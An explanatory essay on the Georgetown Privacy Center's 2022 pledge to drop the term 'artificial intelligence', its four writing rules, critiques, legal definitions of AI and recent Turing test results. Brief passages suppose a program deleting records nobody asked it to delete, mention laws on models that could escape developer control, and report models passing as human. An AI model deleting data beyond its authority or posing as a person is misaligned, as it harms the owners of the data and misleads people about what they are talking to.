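# The Georgetown Privacy Center's pledge to stop using the term "artificial intelligence"

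## What the Privacy Center pledged in 2022, and its four writing rules

The Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law, or Privacy Center, has studied privacy, surveillance and civil rights since 2014. In March 2022 its executive director, Emily Tucker, announced in the essay *Artifice and Intelligence* that the Center would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence," "AI" and "machine learning" in its work. Staff would instead describe the particular technology and name the people and companies behind it. The essay first appeared on the Center's Medium blog, and Tech Policy Press, an online magazine about technology and public policy, republished it on 17 March.

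In everyday use, "artificial intelligence" refers to software that does things people associate with human thought, such as matching faces, ranking job applicants or answering questions in full sentences. Programmers usually build it through "machine learning", in which they run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's output fits a large collection of examples, instead of writing every rule by hand. The linguist Emily Bender recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. She denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies.

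### What the pledge covers

Tucker's decision applies to three terms, and only in the Center's own "institutional vocabulary." She did not drop "algorithm," "software" or "training," all of which appear in her model sentences. She also gave no instruction for quotations, the titles of other people's reports or companies with "AI" in their names, which matters for judging how well the Center has kept its pledge.

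She calls the change a "creative practice" that she hopes will support "intellectual discipline," and denies that it is a creed or an attempt to create new taboos. Her model was the writer James Baldwin, who described learning to use English for his own experience after a long time of only imitating it. She offered the four rules as a starting set to anyone who wanted to join in, and expected the Center to adapt them to different contexts. She calls the discarded terms "crutches" and admits that the Center did not yet know how its writing would change without them.

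Her main reason is that the terms now obscure and glamorize what companies sell, so nearly all the rules require writers to add information that the terms leave out.

### The four rules

The first rule is to be as specific as possible about what a technology is and how it works. Tucker would replace "face recognition uses artificial intelligence" with a sentence saying that tech companies "use massive data sets to train algorithms to match images of human ..." A reader learns from the second version that someone gathered many photographs, that a company trained the software, and that the software compares images. The reader might then ask whose photographs they were. Tucker allows writers to point to an outside source when a full explanation would derail the argument or is beyond the staff's expertise.

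Writers often cannot be specific because a company or an agency keeps the details to itself. Tucker's second rule is to tell the reader when this happens. Instead of writing "employers are using AI to analyze workers' emotions," the Center would write that employers use software "advertised as having the ability to label workers' emotions" from photographs and video. It would add that it does not know how the labeling works, because the vendors treat that information as a trade secret. Writing "advertised" lets Tucker report how the software is sold without conceding that it works.

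The third rule is to name the corporations that make and spread the product. Under this rule, "States use AI to verify the identities of people applying for unemployment benefits" becomes a sentence saying that states contract with ID.me, which uses Amazon Rekognition, "a face matching algorithm." The new version is more useful to a person whose claim the state wrongly refused, because it identifies two companies and a government contract that a journalist can request and a legislator can ask about.

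Last, Tucker wants writers to attribute agency to the people who build and use a technology, and never to the technology itself. Her short example, "machine training" in place of "machine learning," shows that this need not add words. People train machines, while "learning" suggests that the machine does it alone. This is the strictest of the rules, the only one that contains the word "never," and it applies to much more than the three discarded terms. A writer could drop "AI" and still break the rule by writing "the algorithm decided to deny her claim."

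### The rules applied to a new sentence

Take a sentence that Tucker did not discuss: "Schools use AI to detect cheating."

A school that says it uses "artificial intelligence" to catch cheating could mean any of several products. Some programs compare an essay with a store of published text to find copied passages. Others record a student through a webcam during an exam and flag glances away from the screen. A newer kind estimates whether a chatbot wrote the essay. These products work differently and make different kinds of errors, so a writer who wants to be specific has to find out which one the school bought. The makers of chatbot detectors typically collect text by people and text from chatbots, train a model to separate the two, and sell schools the resulting score.

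Such a score means little without an error rate, and educators have reason to doubt these products. A post from NORRAG, an education policy network, assumes that detection software is unreliable. The error rate may be hard to get. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, reported in its December 2025 newsletter that vendors of "AI-enabled" school software give too little information about what their tools can and cannot do. So the writer has to ask the vendor how often its program flags honest work and what text the company trained it on, and report any refusal. Tucker's rule on secrecy concerns failures of transparency by companies and governments, and a writer who has not asked cannot tell whether the company is withholding the information or she has missed it in her own research.

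Naming the company takes a purchase record or a call to the school district. Agency is subtler. Although "schools" is the subject of the sentence, "detect" implies that the software decides whether a student cheated, and it presupposes that the cheating took place. The program only produces a score. The writer has to find out who chose the level above which a score counts as suspicious, and who decides what happens to the student.

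With invented names standing in for real ones, the result might read:

> Teachers in District X run students' essays through a program that Company Y sells. The company trained it on essays by people and on text from chatbots, and its output is a score for how closely an essay resembles the chatbot text. Company Y declined to give us the program's error rate. A teacher who sees a high score decides whether to accuse the student.

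The rewrite uses sixty-four words where the original used six. The research behind it might take an afternoon, or months if the district is slow to answer a records request. The rewrite also covers only one district and one product instead of schools at large, so a writer who wants to make the broad claim would need a survey of what schools buy. It is too long for a headline. "District X teachers screen essays with Company Y's chatbot-text detector" keeps both names in ten words, but it brings back the word "detector".

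In return, a parent who reads the long version knows that the error rate is missing and can complain about that. She also knows that a teacher makes the accusation, so she can talk to the teacher.

### How the Center has written since

A year after the pledge, the Center released *Cop Out*, an interactive online narrative about policing and the courts, which it previewed on 29 March 2023. Staff described it without the term "AI," which many writers would have used throughout on such a subject. They wrote instead of "algorithmic technologies" and "automation," and gave predictive policing, face recognition and risk assessments as examples.

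Georgetown Law's *Cop Out* page follows the rule about agency less well. It does name police, judges and prosecutors as the people using the technologies, as Tucker wanted. But it opens with algorithmic technologies that "increasingly pervade the criminal legal system," without saying who bought them, and goes on to warn that these technologies "can stymie attempts to reconsider" how that system operates. "Algorithmic technologies" is also an umbrella term, hardly narrower than "artificial intelligence," though the list of examples partly makes up for this.

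The Center was still using the same vocabulary three years later. *Whole Worker Surveillance* (Glaberson, Tucker and Solki, 2026), an illustrated booklet, describes what happened to employees of the grocery chain Whole Foods after Amazon bought it in 2017. The Center surveyed and interviewed workers for the booklet between 2024 and 2026, and published it in September 2026. The booklet uses the terms "surveillance tech" and "algorithmic control," and the web page introducing it (Center on Privacy & Technology, *Whole Worker Surveillance*, 2026) refers to "Amazon's algorithmic management style." The term "AI" appears once in the booklet, in a quotation from a worker: "Now we hire through an AI, Paradox." The next quotation reads, "Her name is Sage." The booklet prints both remarks as the workers made them, including the human name.

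*Whole Worker Surveillance* also comes much closer to the specificity that Tucker asked for. Workers describe a program called Project Sriracha, which managers use to schedule staff by their expected productivity at each time of day. They also describe a tool called REX. Managers told workers that it would digitize production and streamline food safety, and then used it to check whether each of them had made enough scans that week. The report mostly names the people or firms responsible, as when it says that companies like Amazon use surveillance tech to find out when workers are organizing. Occasionally it does not, as in "Algorithmic control fundamentally alters the character of the store," which leaves out the managers.

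The Center on Privacy & Technology has avoided the term even when writing about technology companies' influence on education, where it is hard to avoid. On the page *The Library of Babel Group* (2025), staff introduce a network of people who resist that influence. They hope for an education free of "algorithmic logics." The page links to an open letter from educators who refuse to adopt "GenAI" (generative AI, software that produces text or images), but the link text is only "open letter."

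The Center on Privacy & Technology clearly departed from the pledge in one notice on its *Our Work* page from 2025. Announcing a talk by the director of Brazil's data protection authority, staff credited Brazil, in their own words, with "stopping Meta from mining user data for training AI." They named the company and said what it wanted the data for, but to keep the pledge, they would also have had to say what Meta was training.

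Every other "AI" on that page is in a name or title that another organization chose. The Center co-sponsored the launch of a report called "When AI Eats the Manager," from the labor research project Fairwork. One of its staff members spoke at another group's event on "The Impact of AI on Students, Education, and Privacy." A notice about face recognition at the border mentions the company Clearview AI. Two parts of the pledge conflict there, because a writer who follows the rule to name corporations has to use the term "AI."

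No title on the Center on Privacy & Technology's list of publications contains "AI," including those of reports that predate the pledge, such as *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), on police use of face recognition. The Center was already naming the particular technology in its titles, so they are weak evidence that the pledge changed its writing.

A single use of "training AI" in an event notice is weak evidence that the Center has dropped the pledge, especially since Tucker co-wrote a booklet without the term more than a year later. In this sample of its writing, at least, the Center has almost completely stopped using the words it pledged to avoid. It has followed the rules on specificity and agency less consistently. Those rules are harder to follow because violations can't be found by searching for a forbidden word.

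### The university's own usage

The pledge and its writing rules do not bind Georgetown University. The Privacy Center is based at the law school, but Glaberson and colleagues note in the booklet that the university does not fund its programmatic work. Grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations help pay for that work.

In 2026 the university's interim president, Robert Groves, told staff and students that they would soon have access to Gemini, Google's chatbot. His short message, *Generative AI at Georgetown*, used the phrase "generative AI" four times in the body. He also said the university's efforts to understand artificial intelligence began in 2022, the year of Tucker's essay. The interim dean of the Law Center co-signed a follow-up message, *Advancing Georgetown's Human-Centered Approach to AI*, which describes more than a dozen law courses on aspects of AI.

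Usage elsewhere on campus is similar. Georgetown University's guidelines site warns that "AI outputs may sometimes contain bias," without naming a product or company in that sentence. The Massive Data Institute, another Georgetown research center, uses "generative AI" and "AI tools" in a brief on the privacy harms of language models, a topic close to the Privacy Center's own. Groves called the new software "Gemini, Google's AI Assistant," which breaks the pledge's ban on the term but follows its rule on naming the company.

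## The case for dropping the terms

Tucker gives most of her essay to the reasons for the pledge and comes to the four rules only at the end. She starts from a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing and finishes with a view of what privacy is for. In its strongest form, her argument goes like this:

1. Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" and put a game in its place, in which a person tries to tell from typed answers whether she is questioning a human or a computer. He predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines and expect nobody to object.
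2. People now do. Journalists and scholars routinely write that machines judge, decide, recognize and learn.
3. Scientific advance did not bring this about. Technology companies did, through marketing and control of the market, while selling products that apply enormous processing power to data they had gathered under weak regulation.
4. "Artificial intelligence," "AI" and "machine learning" stand where a description of the product should be. Whatever scientists once meant by "artificial intelligence," it now serves mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize."
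5. That suits companies and governments that want power without scrutiny, because such language discourages people from trying to understand the technology.
6. People who think a machine is smarter than they are defer to it, and they stop asking what their own thinking is.
7. Protecting people's chance to ask that question is part of what privacy is for, so a privacy organization has its own reason to give up the terms.

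Readers who accept only that the terms are vague and that the vagueness helps powerful institutions already have a reason to write differently. The rest of the argument explains how the vagueness arose and why a privacy center should care.

Tucker's idea of privacy is unusually wide, since most people mean some control over what others know about them. A year later, Tucker (2023) connected the terms to this everyday sense of privacy in *Our Future Inside The Fifth Column*, which asks why a company would want software that passes for human. Someone shopping for a hammer types a few words into a search engine, but she might tell a chatbot that a vintage chair broke during her move to a new city and that her toolbox went missing. The company can use all of that for advertising. If talk of intelligent machines encourages people to confide in chatbots, those people lose privacy in the everyday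 sense. Tucker calls her account of the companies' motives an educated guess, and she gives no figures on how much more people disclose to chatbots.

### What Turing predicted

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wrote that he believed programmers could, in about fifty years, make a computer play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes. He thought about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. He also predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted."

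In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Tucker saw no sign that Turing's prediction about the game was close to coming true. She thought his prediction about language already had, and her list of verbs does show how common such talk has become. But Turing predicted that nobody would expect to be contradicted for saying that machines think, and anyone who writes that today can expect many people to disagree, including Tucker.

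She also misjudges Turing's attitude. She writes that he "appears to hope affirmatively" for a future in which people can hardly ask whether machines think, but he expresses no such hope in the passage she quotes. He writes "I believe" four times there, and defends publishing his conjectures because they can suggest useful research. On the last page he does express a hope that machines will "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields," but that concerns what machines can do, not how people talk.

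Tucker is right that Turing considered the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion," but she goes too far in denying that he saw the two questions as versions of one another. He called the new question "closely related" to the old one, as Bender also notes, and later described it as "the more accurate form of the question." He conceded that he could not fully abandon the original question, since some readers would reject the substitution, and he answered nine objections to his view.

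The misreading does little to weaken the case for the pledge, because what Turing wanted does not affect who changed the language or whether the change is good.

### AlexNet and the rebranding of machine learning

Tucker bases her claim that companies drove the change on *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), by the technology critic Meredith Whittaker. The turning point in this history is AlexNet, a 2012 program for labeling photographs. Its makers combined neural networks, a decades-old way of building models from examples, with a very large collection of images and graphics chips that did the arithmetic quickly, and the program beat its rivals. Large technology companies already had the data and computers this approach needed. In the passage Tucker quotes, Whittaker describes how they bought laboratories and start-ups, "(re)branded machine learning and other data-dependent approaches as AI,"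 and pitched the result as a tool for almost any purpose.

*Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* adds that companies hired academics who worked on "big data," and that this work was then called "AI." The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also dates the companies' rush to around 2012, but it cites Whittaker, so it adds little independent support. The "AI winters," periods when funders lost interest, offer better evidence that use of the label has tracked funding at least as closely as methods. Bender points out that researchers kept working on the same practical problems during those years, often without calling their work AI.

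By 2023 the business press was complaining about the practice. Axios' *In tech, everything is labeled "AI" now* (2023) reported that companies would put the label on anything they could. The same article traced the boom to "real advances" in software that recognizes and completes patterns, which complicates Tucker's argument. Whittaker attributes the progress of the 2010s to concentrated data and computing power rather than to fundamental breakthroughs in technique. But the software could still have become much better, and AlexNet's victory suggests that it had. People may have begun to say that a program "recognizes" faces partly because it had started to match them reliably. Companies chose the label and profited from it, but the history doesn't show that marketing alone changed the language.

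Bender traces the marketing back further, to the grant proposal in which McCarthy coined the term. She writes that he and his co-authors needed a "wrapper" for a diverse set of problems that would appeal to a funder and distance them from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's neighboring research program. On this account, the term was marketing from the start, not a neutral scientific term that companies later corrupted. That complicates Tucker's history but strengthens her case against the term.

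Bender also explains why one umbrella term is useful to sellers. A fluent chatbot gives a strong impression of a mind, and a company that calls its risk score or face-matching program "AI" transfers some of that impression to a product that has little in common with a chatbot.

### The Baldwin Test

Tucker contrasts the Turing test with what she calls the "Baldwin Test." In *Why I Stopped Hating Shakespeare*, Baldwin (1964) recalls that as a young man he condemned Shakespeare as "one of the authors and architects of my oppression." English seemed to reflect none of his experience as a Black American. Living in France and speaking French led him to suspect that he had only imitated English and might still make it his own. He took encouragement from Shakespeare's bawdiness and from his own ancestors, who had made the blues and jazz in a hostile country.

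Tucker does not explain how to apply the test. Presumably a writer should ask whether her words come from what she knows about a technology or from the company that sells it. Someone who writes that a school "uses AI" is often repeating the company's marketing.

The contrast with Turing is weak. Tucker writes that Turing's test treats the desire to tell the real from the imitation as a distraction, but the interrogator's only task in the game is to tell them apart. Baldwin is an odd choice for another reason too, since he kept the language that had oppressed him and used it to say what he needed. Someone who wanted to keep "AI" and use it more truthfully could quote the same passage. Tucker's best reply is in the essay's last paragraph, where Baldwin makes it the poet's responsibility "to defeat all labels." The Privacy Center is giving up three labels, and it can still describe what they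 covered in other words.

### Intelligence and concealment

Tucker's essay makes two independent claims. The first is that computers are not capable of anything similar to human thought, and the second is that the terms hide who builds a technology, who uses it and how it works.

A description of software can leave out the companies and officials behind it whether or not the software is intelligent. If a state's identity-checking software were as clever as an experienced clerk, "States use AI to verify identities" would still leave out ID.me and Amazon. A writer who is certain that no machine thinks could avoid crediting the software with intelligence by writing that "statistical software rejected four hundred applicants," but her readers still wouldn't know which official bought it or which company made it.

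The rules on being specific, disclosing secrecy and naming corporations depend only on the claim about concealment, so someone who believes that today's models reason could consistently follow all three. The rule on agency depends on both claims. The requirement to name the people who build and use a technology is based on the claim about concealment, but the word "never" is justified only if the technology has no agency of its own.

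Suppose Company Z lets a program manage its accounts, and the program deletes records that nobody asked it to delete. "Company Z deleted the records" names the responsible party but misdescribes what happened. It would be more accurate to write that Company Z gave the program access and the program deleted the records. Tucker could answer that "deleted" describes an operation, as "closed" does when a valve closes, and implies no choice. That seems right, but then the rule allows more verbs than "never" suggests, and writers need a way to tell which verbs are allowed.

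The ban on the three terms also rests partly on each claim. Technical progress could undermine only the claim about intelligence. If machines turned out to be intelligent, "artificial intelligence" would be an accurate name for them, though still a vague one. Tucker seems to allow for this when she writes that computers are not "yet" capable of such things, and models have become far more capable since. The pledge is easier to defend on the ground of concealment.

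Even for accountability, changing the wording helps only partly. Bender cites four reasons from the scholar Helen Nissenbaum why accountability gets lost when organizations hand decisions to software: many people work on each system, licenses deny liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people tend to blame the computer. A writer can stop blaming the computer and name some of the people involved, but can't change the license.

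### Wishful mnemonics

In January 2026 Bender and Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, published a fuller version of the linguistic argument in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. They begin the argument's history with *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), in which the computer scientist McDermott objected to colleagues who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assume what they have to prove. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and advised programmers to call the loop "G0034" instead, then see whether they can convince anyone that G0034 performs some part of understanding.

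McDermott was criticizing his own field, and he ended by calling most of its members responsible people. He wrote that a programmer who uses such a name is begging the question only "until proven innocent," so a program could in principle earn it. Bender and Inie are stricter. They hold that even flawless performance of a task people associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent, so no performance test could show that a machine is.

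The problem extends to the names of tests. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes how researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure. When a program scores well on a test of "reading comprehension," headlines say that computers read better than people, although the test covers only a small part of reading.

Bender and Inie sort anthropomorphizing language into several kinds:

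- **Thought and feeling.** Examples are "think," "understand" and "reasoning." "Ignore" belongs here too, because only something that can pay attention can ignore.
- **Independent action.** In "ChatGPT helps the students," the software is the agent and the people behind it disappear. "Co-write" turns it into a colleague.
- **Communication.** To say that someone "asked" a chatbot and it "told" her something implies that it understood the question and meant to reply.

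Bender and Inie's objection to "asked" goes further than Tucker's rules. "She asked ChatGPT" has a person doing the action and names the product, so it would satisfy the Privacy Center. Bender and Inie also address a much wider audience than Tucker did, since they want scientists, journalists and ordinary speakers to change their habits.

Some of their corrections are hard to accept, such as their denial that these systems make "mistakes." Turing considered the idea that machines cannot make mistakes and found it confused. He distinguished "errors of functioning," such as electrical faults, from "errors of conclusion," such as typing out a false statement. Calling the false statement a mistake requires only that people attach a meaning to the output, so it doesn't imply that the machine has a mind. A writer who gives up the word loses a short way to tell readers that the output was wrong.

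Words like "reasoning" deserve more suspicion because they have a technical meaning as well as an everyday one. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) use the term "glosslighting" for benefiting from a word's human associations, then retreating to its narrow definition when someone objects. They cite the paper that popularized "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a model to produce intermediate text before its answer. The paper's title includes the phrase "Elicits Reasoning," although its text left open whether the model was really reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues require only that the deception's effects be foreseeable, not that anyone intend it. This helps Tucker, whose claim that the public's ignorance and deference are "not an accident" seems to require proof of a plan.

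Bender and Inie recommend that writers instead describe what people use a system to do, often with its input and output. They would say what a model is "good for" rather than what it is "good at," which suggests that it has skills. "ChatGPT helps students with essays" might become "students use ChatGPT to produce drafts from a short description." This is often easier than following Tucker's rule to be specific about how a technology works, because students know what they typed and what they got back, while a company can keep the inner workings secret.

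However, a school choosing software needs to know how well it performs, and a description of its use doesn't include that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a milder proposal that fits this need better. It warns that experts also assume what they need to show when they use words that imply intention, but it recommends "calibrated, capacity-specific descriptions." A writer could then report that a program translates contracts accurately without adding that it understands them.

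Careful writers can change only part of what the public reads, because much of the language that makes these products sound human comes from the products themselves. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) identifies nineteen types of such expressions in the output of language systems, including one system's statement that it can think "empathetically." Bender and Inie likewise criticize chat windows and the pronoun "I," both design choices made by the companies.

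### Products and liability

A day after Bender and Inie's article, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, published a similar appeal. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) ask people to stop describing generative AI as human and to treat it as a product. They would replace "The chatbot changed its mind" with "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs."

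Their best examples show people relying on a chatbot's account of itself. When X temporarily suspended Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, users asked it why and got conflicting explanations. Musk then wrote that Grok did not know the reason. In another case, a mother asked ChatGPT what had gone wrong in conversations during which her son became delusional. It produced a long text that read like self-examination. Anyone who reports that ChatGPT "admitted" its failure treats that text as testimony, but an investigator would need the company's records to establish what happened.

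Williams and Tobin-Miyaji extend the argument to law, which Tucker's essay does not cover. They argue that speaking of a chatbot as responsible for a harm draws attention away from its developer. EPIC has drafted a model law, the People-First Chatbot Bill, that treats chatbots as products and makes developers liable for harm their chatbots cause.

They support this by claiming that generative AI cannot understand or intend anything, but the case for liability doesn't depend on that claim. Employers are often liable for what their employees do at work, even though employees can think. A legislator who was unsure whether chatbots understand anything could still vote for the bill.

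None of these authors has given up "AI" altogether. Bender and Inie usually put it in quotation marks or write "so-called," so readers can see that they reject the term but not which technology they mean. Tucker wrote of "so-called 'artificial intelligence'" in 2023, though she mostly used "chatbot" and "algorithm." She also broke her own rule on agency in that essay by warning of the algorithm's power "to direct, or displace, our thoughts."

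Williams and Tobin-Miyaji complain that people call everything "AI," but they use "AI" and "genAI" without quotation marks throughout their article. They do define "generative AI tools" as language-based tools built on large language models, and that definition is more informative about the article's subject than quotation marks would have been.

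## The case for keeping "AI" and making it more precise

Three months before its New Year's appeal, EPIC published a similar argument for lawmakers, written with the Consumer Federation of America. In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, Williams and Winters (2025) list two dozen kinds of technology that people call "AI," including ChatGPT, Workday's résumé scanner, license plate readers, spam filters, Google Maps and the fingerprint reader on an iPhone. Like Tucker, they call "AI" a marketing term, and they prefer "automated systems" for the whole group. But they keep "generative AI" as the name of one branch and ask legislators to say which technology, setting or harm a bill concerns.

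Williams and Winters' main reason is tactical. None of the "AI bills" of the 2025 session would have regulated everything on the list, yet the shared label lets opponents treat each one as a vote on technological progress. A limit on therapy chatbots then sounds like a threat to a future cancer cure, and legislators who feel they don't understand the technology back away. Williams and Winters suggest rules that are less open to this attack because legislators can judge them without an opinion on AI as a whole: a criminal ban on sexual deepfakes made without consent, tests for accuracy and bias before anyone sells or uses a decision system, and a ban on chatbots doing work that requires a license.

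A defender of the pledge would point out that all three rules also work without the word "AI." "Automated systems" is if anything broader, since it includes elevators and thermostats, but it doesn't raise expectations such as a cure for cancer. The advantage of "AI" is that it reaches an audience, since a voter who wants to know her senator's record on AI will not search for "automated systems." That matters more to groups that lobby for bills than to a research center writing about police software or grocery workers.

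### Brookings and the four rules

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) gives more detailed drafting advice. It recommends that statutes say systems "detect, classify, cluster, score, rank, and optimize," and reserve "decide" for a human or institutional act with legal or material effects. Under this rule, a program can rank applicants, but the agency decides whom to refuse. This is more usable than Tucker's "never," which left it unclear which verbs a writer may use for a program. "Detect" is the weak verb on the list, as the cheating example showed.

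Most of the advice matches Tucker's four rules, adapted for legislation. On specificity, Brookings warns against buying a system described only as able to "see an apple" and would have the buyer set testable requirements for image conditions, performance and tolerance for error. On secrecy, Tucker could only tell her readers what a vendor was withholding, but a legislature can compel disclosure. Brookings would have it require documentation of training data and performance gaps even where trade secrets rule out a full explanation. Naming companies is harder, because a statute has to cover whoever wins the next contract. Brookings therefore relies mainly on roles such as developer and deployer, though it would also let statutes and agency guidance identify a particular contractor.

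The article does not name Tucker, but two passages closely resemble her essay. It calls "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" possible "placeholders" for more precise descriptions, while Tucker wrote that the terms "placehold" for "scrupulous descriptions." It also replaces "AI verifies identity" with a sentence about a contractor and a face-matching algorithm, which is nearly her ID.me example. Whether or not the article drew on her essay, a large policy institute was recommending most of her rules four years later while still writing "AI systems" throughout.

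That compromise may not be stable. Rehak (2021) argues in *The Language Labyrinth* that words like "learning" and "recognition" are harmless among AI specialists, who know their limits, but become misleading in journalism and politics. On that view, such words are poorly suited to statutes. Still, anyone writing about all these systems at once needs a collective term for them, and the Privacy Center itself uses "algorithmic technologies."

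### Four legal definitions

Officials applying a law have to know which systems it covers, and their intuitions about what counts as "AI" are unreliable. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in Seattle which found that city employees did not consider license plate readers, or software that compares booking photos, to be AI. Williams and Winters include license plate readers on their list.

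Krafft and colleagues also surveyed AI researchers and compared their answers with published policy documents. The researchers favored definitions based on what a system technically does, while definitions in the policy documents tended to be based on comparisons with human thought and behavior. Those comparisons fit imagined future machines better than software already in use, so lawmakers who define AI this way may overlook present harms.

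Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook from the policy program Aspen Digital, trace nearly all legal definitions of AI to four families:

| Origin | What falls inside | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US defense act, 2018 | Anything that fits one of five descriptions, such as a system "designed to think or act like a human" | Takes in ordinary automation, which suits a budget better than a regulation |
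| OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, 2019 | A machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" toward human-defined objectives | Depends on a list of outputs that can go out of date |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2019 | A computational process that makes or supports decisions affecting consumers | Lets companies describe their processes as less automated than they are |
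| EU AI Act, 2024 | A general-purpose model that can "competently" perform many distinct tasks | Leaves "competently" undefined |

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 exposed a gap in the OECD's list of outputs. An essay or a picture is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, so the OECD added "content." It also replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives" and wrote that a system "infers" how to generate its outputs. Margaret Mitchell, who reviews the revision in the handbook, objects that it leaves out the people who build the system and that "infers" suggests a machine that thinks. She adds that the new text covers conventional weather forecasting but misses rule-based programs that people do call AI. The revision moved the OECD's definition further from Tucker's rule on agency.

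The "automated decision system" definition needed no such repair, because it depends on how people use an output, not on how software produces it. If a benefits office asks a chatbot which claims look suspicious and acts on the reply, the chatbot supports a decision, just as an older risk score would. The definition is durable partly because it covers less. It excludes a companion chatbot that a lonely teenager comes to depend on, since nobody is making a decision about the teenager. B Cavello, writing in the same handbook, thinks programs that carry out tasks for a user may still force a revision, because the bill's later version doesn't define "decision".

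The Privacy Center endorsed the 2019 bill three years before the pledge, although the bill's definition includes "artificial intelligence techniques" as an example. Deleting the phrase would change little. In February 2022, six weeks before Tucker's essay, the sponsors introduced a new version that replaced "makes a decision" with wording about a computation whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment." Cavello explains that the old phrase anthropomorphized the systems. The change resembles Tucker's fourth rule, but the new version kept the term "artificial intelligence," which she was about to give up. Neither bill became law.

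Legislators can also use a better definition to block regulation. Williams and Winters cite House Republicans' failed attempt to block state AI regulation as the most visible recent use of the argument that rules threaten AI development. According to Adams and colleagues, that proposal took its approach to definition from the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Had it passed, a category designed for regulating automated decisions would have helped stop states from regulating them.

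### When a law needs a term for the technology

Garcia, Tursman and colleagues end the handbook's online edition with an essay on when not to define AI. They recommend considering technology-neutral law, which regulates conduct or harm without naming the technology. Discrimination, unsafe products and deception are all older than AI. They observe that even in laws that define AI, other terms, such as "deployer" and "consequential decision", often determine who has to do what. They also warn about writing current technology into law. Early American telecommunications law assumed voice calls over dedicated circuits, and regulators later struggled to classify data networks.

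A rule on public benefits shows how this can work:

> No agency may refuse or reduce a benefit unless an official has reviewed the evidence, can explain the reasons and has the authority to change the outcome.

The rule covers a chatbot, a purchased risk score and a simple spreadsheet. A woman who loses her benefits doesn't have to prove that the agency's software counts as AI, which would be very hard if the vendor kept its workings secret. California's privacy regulator adopted a similar test for businesses in 2025. Under that test, a human reviewer counts only if that person knows how to interpret the software's output, considers other relevant information and can change the decision. The regulator defined "automated decisionmaking technology" because the rules give consumers rights over that technology specifically, but the definition doesn't depend on whether the software is AI.

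California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most powerful models, could not work this way. Legislators worried about models that might help someone build a weapon or escape their developers' control, and wanted companies to disclose how they manage such risks. A law that applied only after an injury would come too late, and a rule about decisions affecting individuals might have no decision to apply to, so the legislature had to specify which models it meant.

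It first defined a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It then defined a "frontier model" as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Without the first definition, a large enough physics simulation might count as a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act also uses "frontier model". From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

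These definitions can also become outdated. Miranda Bogen notes in the handbook that California's may not cover the computing power a model uses after release, smaller models that developers derive from large ones, or groups of small models working together. The law therefore requires an annual review. The European Commission put its threshold for general-purpose models, 10²³ operations, in guidelines that it can revise without amending the AI Act.

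So legislators sometimes need a category for the technology, but it is less clear that they need the words "artificial intelligence." SB 53 defines a foundation model as "an artificial intelligence model" that meets the three conditions, but the conditions and the threshold determine nearly all of what the law covers. The Privacy Center could tell its readers more by writing about "companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ operations" than about "AI companies." A legislature has reason to be more cautious about dropping the words, since a company's lawyers might exploit any doubt about what "model" means.

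### Whether the word has become more accurate

Part of Tucker's case depended on what computers could do in 2022. She wrote that they were not yet capable of anything similar to human intelligence, and she saw no sign of a program that people would reliably mistake for a person.

The second judgment is out of date. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had judges chat with a person and a program at the same time and then pick the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person fluent in internet slang, judges picked it 73 percent of the time after five minutes, as Dolan reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026). Without that character, the figure fell to 36 percent, which still satisfies Turing's forecast that judges would be wrong at least 30 percent of the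 time. Judges picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, 23 percent of the time. In a later experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, they took GPT-5 for the human 59 percent of the time.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a model. The judges' final verdicts were correct in 17 games, incorrect in 16 and undecided in three, though 36 games are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the judges. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues disagree that models have passed. They followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. But they tested GPT-4, and its successor GPT-4o also did badly in Jones and Bergen's experiments, so the older model may explain much of the difference.

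Passing the test is weak evidence of intelligence. Judges mostly made small talk and tended to take a typo or a gap in knowledge as a sign of a human, so a program can do better by hiding what it knows. Bergen told Dolan that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness."

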